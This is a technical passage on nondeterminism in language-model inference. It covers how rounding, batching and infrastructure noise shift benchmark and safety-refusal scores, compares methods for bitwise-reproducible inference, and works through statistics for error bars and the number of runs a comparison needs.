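Rounding probably starts many of the divergences at temperature 0. With nano-agent, Qwen3-32B's runs first diverged at a median of token 32, which is usually too early for a tool to have returned anything. In the example where two runs split after 93 tokens, the model had not yet called a tool. One run then searched a single file, added the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

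However, we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the spread in scores comes from rounding. Tools can return different results, commands can time out, and Devstral-2 ran on its developer's servers, where Bjarnason and colleagues could not control the batches or the software. Separating these causes would require repeating the runs with bitwise identical inference or with recorded tool results.

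Tests of other agents found spreads of a similar size, though they do not separate rounding from sampling or from the environment either:

- *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, ran eight recent agents three times each. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top two agents and the last one kept their places in every round, while several in the middle swapped.
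- *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether models can operate particle physics software. It repeated 28 tasks five times on ten model setups. Of the 280 combinations of task and setup, 49 passed in some runs and failed in others, but the average score had a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated one trained model twice. The scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a finance test with 50 tasks.

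The choice of scale can make the same kind of instability look larger. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rated five models on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, using the Elo system that also ranks chess players. Over three runs of the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2's average rating fell from 1,832 to 1,483, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29 points. In one difficult contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points, whereas an ordinary benchmark would count a difference of one correct answer.

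### Memory limits and other infrastructure

The computer an agent runs its tools on can also change the score, even if the model's arithmetic is identical. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. It recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no limit.

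The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Two effects contributed:

1. **Fewer crashes.** Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a program briefly used too much memory. With three times the recommended resources, only 2.1% did. The score hardly changed, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway.
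2. **More ways to solve a task.** Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Agents could now install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on 227 problems from SWE-bench. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

This effect is mostly systematic, although Anthropic calls it noise. Repeating the test under the same tight limit would give a similarly low score each time, so averaging the runs would not reveal the problem. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this.

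Infrastructure trouble can also change which questions are included in a score. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026, first released in December 2025) ran such a test repeatedly on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

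For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often one response had the same label as the majority of the five. The labels matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. A single run would therefore mislabel about 11 of the 876 requests at temperature 0 and about 85 at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of single runs, because the response being checked is also one of the five that decide the majority.

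Some of the other models were less steady. At temperature 0, the share of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs was 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B. At temperature 1, the shares ranged from 12.6% to 23.6%.

Some of the label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. Larsen found 643 requests for which Llama's five responses were byte-for-byte identical, and the judge labelled one of them inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 had only 154 such requests, and the judge was inconsistent on nine. At least nine of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 were therefore measurement errors. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81, but requests with varying responses may differ from the rest. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to its inconsistency.

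Requests were least stable when it was unclear what the model should do. For Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels across all temperatures agreed.

Changing the inference engine can also affect safety results. Pape and colleagues found that the share of successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 points between engines on JailbreakBench, which tests models with prompts designed to get around their safety training.

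### Why some scores move more than others

The number of questions has the most predictable effect on the spread. With 500 questions of the same kind instead of 30, the spread should be about a quarter as large. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that would reduce the 9.15 points on AIME'24 to 2.2. The measured spread on MATH500 is 1.04 points, probably because the model solves about 87% of those problems, leaving fewer that it might get either right or wrong.

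A question adds to the spread only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't. Scores on very hard problems can therefore be stable, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that scores vary more on harder problems. On the hard LiveCodeBench set, every text from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 varied with the configuration. The model still solved between 7 and 9 of the 123 problems in each of the six A100 configurations, because its texts for most problems, though different, were all wrong. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 53% of the SWE-Bench-Verified tasks at least once in five attempts but only 16% all five times, so its result varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

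Long answers and near-ties between tokens make the text more likely to change, but once nearly every text changes, further token changes have little effect on the score. On MATH500, the reasoning models' answers varied far more in length than the ordinary models' answers, yet the standard deviations of their scores were 1.0 and 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 for the ordinary models.

Token limits, which explained nearly all the changed answers from reasoning models in Jones's main test, can matter for short answers too. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K questions with different limits:

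| Limit on answer length | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 tokens | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.2% | 93.2% |

The answers averaged about 290 tokens when they had room to finish. With a limit of 256, many stopped just before the result, so a slightly shorter explanation could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The limit of 32,768 tokens may also have contributed to the spread on AIME'24, where answer lengths varied by thousands of tokens.

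## Can runs be made identical, and at what cost?

A server returns the same bits for a repeated request if it always adds the same numbers in the same order. Engineers have found several ways to ensure this on one machine, some of which add less than 1% to the running time while others make it several times longer. Keeping results identical is harder when the type or number of GPUs changes.

### Batch-invariant kernels

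A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, it uses the same tile size and tensor-core instruction for every batch and does not switch to split-K when the batch is small. For attention, it either leaves each request's sum whole or always splits it at the same places, such as after every 256 stored tokens. A context of 1,000 tokens is then always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even if the other requests already keep every core busy.

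Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to their workload. On one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues found that NVIDIA's standard library reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel published by Thinking Machines peaked at 194 trillion, 63% lower. Thinking Machines had reported a slowdown of about 20%, according to Cooper and colleagues. Matrix size probably explains part of the difference between the two reported slowdowns, since *CoRun* reports that the slowdown grows with the length of the sums, up to 36-fold in its tests.

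vLLM and SGLang, another widely used program for running language models, had both adopted batch-invariant kernels by January 2026. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when all requests were available at the start. In August 2026 *CoRun* tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM 0.25.0 and found losses of up to 74%.

Deterministic kernels slow down every request in the batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use these kernels, and throughput fell by more than half, to 415 tokens per second.

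### LayerCast

With higher precision, the order of addition can still change, but the resulting differences are smaller. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights of the matrix multiplications in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. All arithmetic is in FP32, but only one matrix at a time is held in FP32, so LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32.

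With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged between configurations, compared with over 90% in BF16. The model's scores in six A100 configurations covered these ranges:

| Test | BF16 | LayerCast | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 36.7–53.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| MATH500 | 85.4–88.6% | 86.6–86.8% | 86.6–87.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 69.8–74.2% | 73.1–74.2% | 73.1–73.6% |
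| LiveCodeBench, medium | 27.2–32.0% | 29.6–30.6% | 30.1–30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 5.7–7.3% | 4.9–5.7% | 4.9–5.7% |

LayerCast saves memory but not time. The GPU still has to read an FP32 copy of every matrix and cannot use its fast 16-bit circuits. On an A6000 GPU, Chu and colleagues found that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters took about 4.5 to 4.7 times as long with LayerCast as in BF16.

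No level of precision rules out flips completely. Cooper and colleagues measured the logit gap at each of 2.6 million steps. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1 and about 0.01% were below 0.001, so even very small noise can flip a token.

### LLM-42: generate first, then check

Gond and colleagues built a system called LLM-42 that lets the fast kernels make occasional flips and then repairs them:

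1. Process the prompt separately, so that other requests cannot affect it.
2. Generate a few dozen tokens with the ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is running.
3. Pass these tokens through the model again in a group of fixed size, and see which token the model now chooses at each position. The size of the group never changes, so the order of addition doesn't either.
4. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, add the token that the checking pass chose there, and discard the rest.
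5. Replace the stored keys and values with those from the checking pass, so that small differences in them cannot affect later tokens.

The user receives only checked tokens. Each check adds at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. Checking also takes much less time than generating the tokens again, because the model can process many known tokens at once. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, only about 2% less than the ordinary server.

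Checking more tokens together is more efficient per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. With live traffic, Llama-3.1-8B had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32, and 46% with groups of 256. The 6.8% figure agrees with the flip rate of 0.48% per token that Chu and colleagues measured for the same model on MATH500, which would waste about 7% of tokens in groups of 32. Gond and colleagues check small groups from several requests in one pass, which keeps checking efficient and limits the work lost to a mismatch.

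The evidence conflicts on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs deterministic output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. *CoRun* found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. In its tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of tokens for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a tiny difference can switch a token to another expert. Gond and colleagues regenerated at most 11% of tokens in any of their eight workloads, but they measured speed on only one model, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. All their requests were also available at the start, which kept batch sizes steady.

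LLM-42 is therefore most attractive when only a few requests need identical output. Its prototype also briefly pauses every request during a check and cannot reuse stored prompts from earlier requests.

### MarginGate: check only the close decisions

Most of LLM-42's checks confirm tokens that were not at risk of changing. MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, runs a check only when the gap between the top two logits falls below a threshold. If the check chooses a different token, MarginGate emits that token and replaces the keys and values stored for the current position. It leaves earlier positions alone because the differences there do not grow before the token changes.

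To set the threshold, Chu and colleagues raised it for each model until every test answer matched a deterministic reference. With batches of 8 on an A6000, the extra time compared with ordinary BF16 was:

| Model | Threshold | Steps checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
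| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The method saves the most time for models that rarely have small gaps, but for the reasoning model in the last row it takes longer than checking everything. The savings also depend on batch size. With batches of 64, the extra time for Llama-3.1-8B rises to 74% with MarginGate and 107% with LLM-42.

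MarginGate's guarantee is weaker than LLM-42's, because a flip at an unchecked step goes unnoticed. Chu and colleagues' advance noise measurements for Llama-3.1-8B suggested that a threshold of 1.8 would be enough, but some answers still differed at 2.0. Their reported match rates are consistent with a test of 120 answers per model. Even if those answers were independent, 120 matches out of 120 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. The answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, and longer reasoning would give more chances to miss a flip.

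### CoRun and BlockLock: keep the batch the same shape

The CoRun system, from August 2026, can keep standard kernels because most are position-invariant, and it fixes the batch size instead. It processes prompts one at a time, then generates text in a batch that always has 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. It turns off split-KV during generation and adds partial totals from different GPUs in a fixed order. Each request keeps its own random number generator, so sampling with a seed is also repeatable.

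On three large models, *CoRun* reports 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gain depends on having enough requests to fill the batch, so CoRun suits a large benchmark run better than a chat server with few requests. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had room for more than 64 requests.

The check of CoRun's determinism was small. For each model, it compared 32 prompts run alone and in a batch, with at most eight new tokens per prompt. At the flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% measured for other models, an ordinary server would produce only about one to three flips in 256 tokens, so matching text alone would be weak evidence of determinism. But the check also required the probability of every chosen token to match exactly, which is a much more sensitive test.

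Processing prompts one at a time is slower than processing them in batches. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps batching but fixes the number of requests in a batch and pads every prompt to a set width, a multiple of 64 tokens, so that the other prompts can change without altering the shape of the calculation. This took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, and was 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The paper's imitation of CoRun took more than three times as long as ordinary batching.

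Fixing the shape does not make runs identical if a kernel gives different results when it repeats the same calculation. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt on its own several times on an H100 and got different texts. At step 280, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which swapped the top two tokens. The cause was the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and the differences disappeared when they turned it off. Horace He got identical bits every time he repeated a matrix multiplication, but this result shows that other kernels may vary.

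### Changing the number of GPUs

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea of a fixed order of addition to several GPUs with what they call Tree-Based Invariant Kernels. Suppose the software divides a long sum into four blocks, A, B, C and D, and always combines their totals as

(A + B) + (C + D).

One GPU can compute (A + B) + (C + D) by itself. With two GPUs, one computes A + B, the other computes C + D, and they add the results. With four, each GPU computes the total for one block, and they add the totals in the same pairs. The additions are the same in all three cases, so the result is bitwise identical. Zhang and colleagues used this method to get the same output for each question across all 12 of their runtime configurations.

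### Changing the type of GPU

Different types of GPU can round differently inside their tensor cores, so adding the same numbers in the same order may still give different bits. In September 2026 Cooper and colleagues introduced ReproFuse, which multiplies matrices on the GPU's ordinary FP32 circuits instead of its tensor cores. The IEEE standard specifies the results of FP32 circuits exactly. ReproFuse does not use an autotuner. It splits each sum based only on the size of the matrices and always adds the pieces in the same order.

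ReproFuse's matrix multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in every test. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads weights from memory in BF16 and converts them to FP32 only inside the processor.

Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, only one problem still produced different text on different GPUs. Two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100 but very slightly different scores on the other two GPUs. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

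The H100's agreement with the A100 and L40S still depends partly on chance. The logit gap was bitwise identical at 98.4% of steps between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% between the H100 and the others. The remaining differences were usually too small to change a token. A bitwise guarantee for the whole model would also need fixed kernels for attention and normalisation. Cooper and colleagues have not tested ReproFuse on GPUs from other manufacturers.

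A less demanding goal is to keep the final answer the same without requiring identical bits. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found that most rounding error arises when a kernel finishes an FP32 calculation and rounds the result to 16 bits. Their method, HEAL, preserves more digits at that point. For matrix multiplication, it splits each input into a main part and a small remainder, much as 1.234567 can be written as 1.234 + 0.000567. The tensor cores multiply both parts in FP16, and the software adds the results. For attention, HEAL stores keys and values as scaled 16-bit integers, which usually keep more precision than 16-bit floating point in the same space.

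Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using two types of NVIDIA GPU and AMD's MI300X. They counted how many answers differed from those of an FP32 run on an H100:

| Method | Answers that differed, by model | Time per token, Qwen3-14B on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.0–16.5% | 42 ms |
| TF32 with LayerCast | 2.0–3.8% | 115 ms |
| FP32 with LayerCast | 0–0.01% | 547 ms |
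| HEAL | 0.06–0.10% | 92 ms |

With HEAL, about three to five answers in 4,500 changed, and runs took a little over twice as long as with BF16. The table also shows that much of the benefit of FP32 disappears if the software uses TF32 instead, as vLLM's attention kernels did by default, so a run labelled FP32 needs checking. FP32 took 13 times as long as BF16 on the H100 but only 4.4 times as long on the MI300X, where 16-bit arithmetic has a smaller speed advantage.

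### What still has to stay fixed

Someone who wants to repeat a run elsewhere has to know which changes each method tolerates:

| Method | What can change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, LLM-42 | Other requests and batch size | GPU type, number of GPUs, software |
| MarginGate | Other requests and batch size, if the threshold catches every flip | GPU type, number of GPUs, software |
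| CoRun | Other requests, up to a set maximum | GPU type, number of GPUs, software, maximum batch size |
| BlockLock | The content and length of other requests | GPU type, number of GPUs, software, batch size, padding |
| Tree-Based Invariant Kernels | Batch size and number of GPUs | GPU type, software |
| ReproFuse | GPU type and batches of up to 64, for matrix multiplication | Software |
| LayerCast, HEAL | Hardware and batch size, with occasional differences | Nothing exactly, but no bitwise guarantee |

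Changing the library version is still a problem for all the bitwise methods. Cooper and colleagues installed identical software on all their machines, so even their comparison of GPU types did not include a library update. The safest way to repeat an old run exactly is to keep the old software and a GPU that can run it.

People who use a model through a company's service control none of these things, so only the company can offer them identical runs. With LLM-42, it could let users ask for deterministic output on a single request without slowing the others much. In January 2026, however, Gond and colleagues described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

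### Uses of identical runs

Some software bugs appear only when particular requests share a batch. If engineers can repeat the calculation exactly, they can remove one possible cause at a time until the bug disappears. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a change fixed the bug or merely produced different text.

Regression tests, which developers run after changing a program to check that nothing else broke, have the same difficulty. When Qi and colleagues changed only the batch, the model made a different tool call on two of 188 test queries. A regression test that required exact matches would have reported two failures even though the new code had no fault.

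Auditors may need to replay a model's exact response after a disputed decision. Cooper and colleagues give finance, healthcare and law as examples, and note that developers of AI agents rely on exact replay to undo and debug an agent's actions. To make an audit possible, the company would have to keep the original software and settings as well as the prompt. An identical replay confirms what the model produced, but not that the answer was right.

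Reinforcement learning uses two programs and assumes that both run the same model. One generates answers. The other recomputes the probability of each token in those answers and adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely. According to Zhang and colleagues, the training program typically keeps each matrix multiplication on one GPU, while the generating program spreads it over several for speed. As a result, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, which can make training less effective or even cause it to collapse. When both programs used Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, the difference in probabilities was exactly zero.

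## What can a single run show, and what should be reported?

Deterministic software gives the same score every time, but that score can still be far from the model's typical performance. To judge how much we can conclude from a score, we have to separate the reasons it might have come out differently.

### Three sources of error

The benchmark could have contained other questions of the same kind, the model could have sampled different tokens in its answers, and the GPU, batch size or software could have been different.

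Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to add up the first two. Miller treats the N questions as a random selection from an imaginary, unlimited supply. As before, pᵢ is the chance that the model answers question i correctly. If the model answers every question K times, the variance of its average score is

V/N + S/(NK),

where V is the variance of pᵢ from question to question and S is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). More questions reduce both terms, while more answers per question reduce only the second.

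Greedy decoding involves no sampling, but rounding has a similar effect, so pᵢ becomes the share of equally valid runtime configurations in which the model gets question i right. A configuration can also shift many questions in the same direction, as when looser memory limits raised Claude's score on Terminal-Bench by 6 points. This adds a third term, C/M, where C is the variance of these shifts and M is the number of configurations tried. If every run uses the same configuration, M is 1, and adding questions or runs won't reduce this term.

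Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, report enough to estimate the first two terms for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They sampled ten runs on AIME'24 and three on MATH500. When every answer is simply right or wrong, V + S equals s(1 − s), where s is the average score. The spread between runs gives S, and the remainder is V:

| | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
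|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 | 500 |
| Average score | 52.3% | 94.1% |
| Standard deviation from run to run | 6.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Standard deviation from choice of questions | 6.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Both together, one run | 9.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Both together, average of ten runs | 6.9 points | 1.0 points |

Repeating the AIME test ten times removes most of the run-to-run error but leaves three quarters of the total error, because its 30 questions are a small sample of possible math problems.

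A single run can supply its own error bar. Since V + S = s(1 − s), the standard error of one run is

√(s(1 − s)/N),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. That is about 18 points for the AIME score in the table and 2 points for the MATH500 score. The interval covers the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, though one run cannot show how much each contributes. It leaves out any shift that comes from the configuration.

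The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Some reading tests ask many questions about the same passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage gets several wrong. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to a claim about mathematical ability, but not to a claim about these particular 30 problems.

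### The largest possible spread between runs

If the questions stay fixed and the model answers each one independently, question i adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the number of correct answers. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the score:

run-to-run variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N.

The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest at pᵢ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 0.5/√N, which is 9.13 percentage points for 30 questions, 2.24 for 500 and 1.38 for the 1,319 questions of GSM8K.

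A model reaches this ceiling only if it has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Some questions come close to that. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o 41 data-science questions 100 times each at temperature 1. Fully correct and failed answers were almost equally common on the hard questions about building predictive models, while results on the easy data-preparation questions did not vary.

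The ceiling on the standard deviation is a useful check on published figures. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that standard deviations across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points, but a standard deviation of 15 points is impossible for independent answers to 30 or 40 questions. A figure caption in the same paper says results varied by up to 15%, so the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In their table of results, no standard deviation on AIME'24 is above 8.9 points.

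The 9.15 points that Yuan and colleagues measured across 12 configurations is also just over the limit. One explanation is that an estimate from 12 values is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 6.5 points and the limit. The 9.15 is also the largest of the 20 deviations they report for BF16, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. Their other three 16-bit deviations for reasoning models on AIME'24 were 4.6, 5.7 and 6.0, close to the 6.3 in the table above.

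The alternative is that some configurations really are better than others. Answers to different questions would then improve or worsen together, and the ceiling would no longer apply. An appendix by Yuan and colleagues splits the results by hardware, with three batch sizes in each group:

| Hardware | Standard deviation across batch sizes |
|---|---|
| 2 L40S | 3.33 points |
| 4 L40S | 13.47 points |
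| 2 A100 | 5.78 points |
| 4 A100 | 5.09 points |

Much of the spread comes from the runs on four L40S GPUs. Their three scores, each out of 30, have a standard deviation of 13.47 percentage points, so the best and worst must be seven or eight questions apart, although only the batch size changed. If hardware had no effect, the average scores of the four hardware groups would still differ at least this much about one time in six.

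Their sampled runs are a better test, because averaging removes most of the chance variation. If the A100 configurations were equally good and single runs varied by 6.3 points, averages of 16 runs should vary by about 1.6 points and averages of 64 by about 0.8. The measured values were 1.7 and 0.4. These results show no sign of a systematic difference between those configurations, so the 9.15 is more likely to be an imprecise estimate. Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the sampling test on the L40S, so a real problem with one set-up remains possible there.

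### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two systems have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ, and we want to detect a true difference of Δ. We accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of runs each system needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)².

For σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points this gives 8.8, or about 9 runs per system. A deviation of 1.5 points is realistic for coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified. AIME'24 needs far more:

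| Run-to-run deviation | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 6.3 points (AIME'24) | 624 runs | 156 runs | 25 runs |

The formula treats σ as known. Researchers who estimate it from the same few runs need one or two more.

With one run per system, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 2.8σ, which is about 4 points in the first row and 17 in the second. One run of each model is therefore enough to establish a 20-point lead on AIME'24, but not a 10-point lead.

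Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. If scores have a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs, ten runs per system are enough to detect a difference of about 8 points. Averages of ten runs still vary by chance, and five such averages would typically span 4 to 5 points. When the same researchers repeated AIME'24 on five computer clusters, the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by up to 6 points. They present this as an effect of hardware, but chance could explain much of it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 8-point range they found for a smaller model.

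### Comparing answers to the same questions

Nine runs per system can show which one is better on the benchmark's own questions. The error from the choice of questions remains, but a paired comparison reduces it. If both systems answer the same questions, and both find the same ones hard, an unlucky selection lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. With equal variances V and a correlation of ρ between the two systems' pᵢ, the variance of the difference from this source is

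2V(1 − ρ)/N.

A correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' pᵢ halves the variance of the difference. For 500 questions whose pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12. With unlimited runs, the standard error of the difference is then 1.8 points if the systems answer separate sets of questions and 1.3 if they answer the same set. Even with the same set, a 2-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors. Nine runs could therefore show that one system is better on these 500 problems, but not that it is better at problems of this kind.

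Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. However, the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes gives a variance of 1/12, for which about 730 questions are enough. By the same formula, asking each question ten times instead of once on GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.

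Pairing is especially effective when the two systems are versions of the same model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, developed a test for companies that speed up a model and want to know whether it has become less accurate:

1. Run the original and the new version on the same questions.
2. Ignore every question that both get right or both get wrong.
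3. Count the questions that only the original gets right (b) and those that only the new version gets right (c).
4. If accuracy has not changed, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to go either way. Calculate the chance of getting b or more heads in b + c coin tosses.

This is a one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers get worse and 40 get better, so the score falls by 2 points. The chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 2.8%, so this split is good evidence of a real decline. Someone who treated the two scores as independent would calculate a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference and dismiss the drop as noise.

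Kübler and colleagues tried the test on Llama-3.1-8B with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The original ran in BF16 on eight H100 GPUs:

| Change | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| None, same command again | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
| One GPU | 2.4% | +0.01 points |
| A100 GPUs | 2.7% | +0.14 points |
| Another inference engine | 2.8% | +0.08 points |
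| Model compressed to an 8-bit format | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| Attention and its stored keys and values in 8 bits | 9.0% | −0.79 points |

The test found a significant decline only in the last row. The two 8-bit versions switched nearly the same number of answers, so the number of switches alone would not have distinguished the harmful change from the harmless one.

With this many questions, one run of each version was enough to detect a loss of less than a point, because random switches in both directions largely cancel. The smallest decline the researchers report as significant, 0.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter model, is less certain. They combine the benchmarks in three ways and flag a decline if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which increases the risk of a false alarm.

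They also found that they could save computing time by leaving out questions on which the original model's results don't vary. They ran that model ten times at a low temperature on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining 6,428 questions included 86% to 89% of the switches that two compressed versions later caused. The shortened test can only be used to detect a decline, because its scores are not comparable with those on the full set.

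### Published gains and rankings

Many claims of progress rest on differences smaller than these calculations require. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other groups had built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by further training with reinforcement learning. The developers of one family, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests. The retest used ten runs on AIME'24 and ten on the following year's competition. These are the gains over the original model, which scored 28.7% and 22.3%, with standard errors calculated from the published deviations:

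| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 2.9 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 |

The paper's opening figure shows all the improvements lying within the range of the original model's single runs. A lucky run of the original could therefore match any of the new models, so comparing single runs provides little evidence of improvement. Some of the gains may still be real, because averages of ten runs are about three times as precise as single runs, and three of the gains on AIME'24 are more than twice their standard error.

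Only DeepScaleR gained as much on the newer questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the other models had overfit the older test. The choice of questions could also explain part of the drop, since each competition has 30 questions.

A single run can also rank models or strategies wrongly. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, such as having a model write several answers and take a vote, with 30 runs of each combination tested. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of comparisons between single runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. Running each of the top two strategies once would therefore put the wrong one first almost a quarter of the time. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, comparing averages of five runs would raise the 77% to about 95%.

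The results of Potatmitis and colleagues are also consistent with the assumption, made by the formula for run-to-run variance, that questions vary independently. They divided the variance of scores on individual questions among several causes. Differences between whole runs, in which one run does better or worse on questions in general, accounted for only about 1%. About a quarter remained after they had allowed for the task, the system, the question and the number of tokens. They call this part unexplained, but it is probably mostly the variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) that arises when the same system gets the same question right in one run and wrong in the next.

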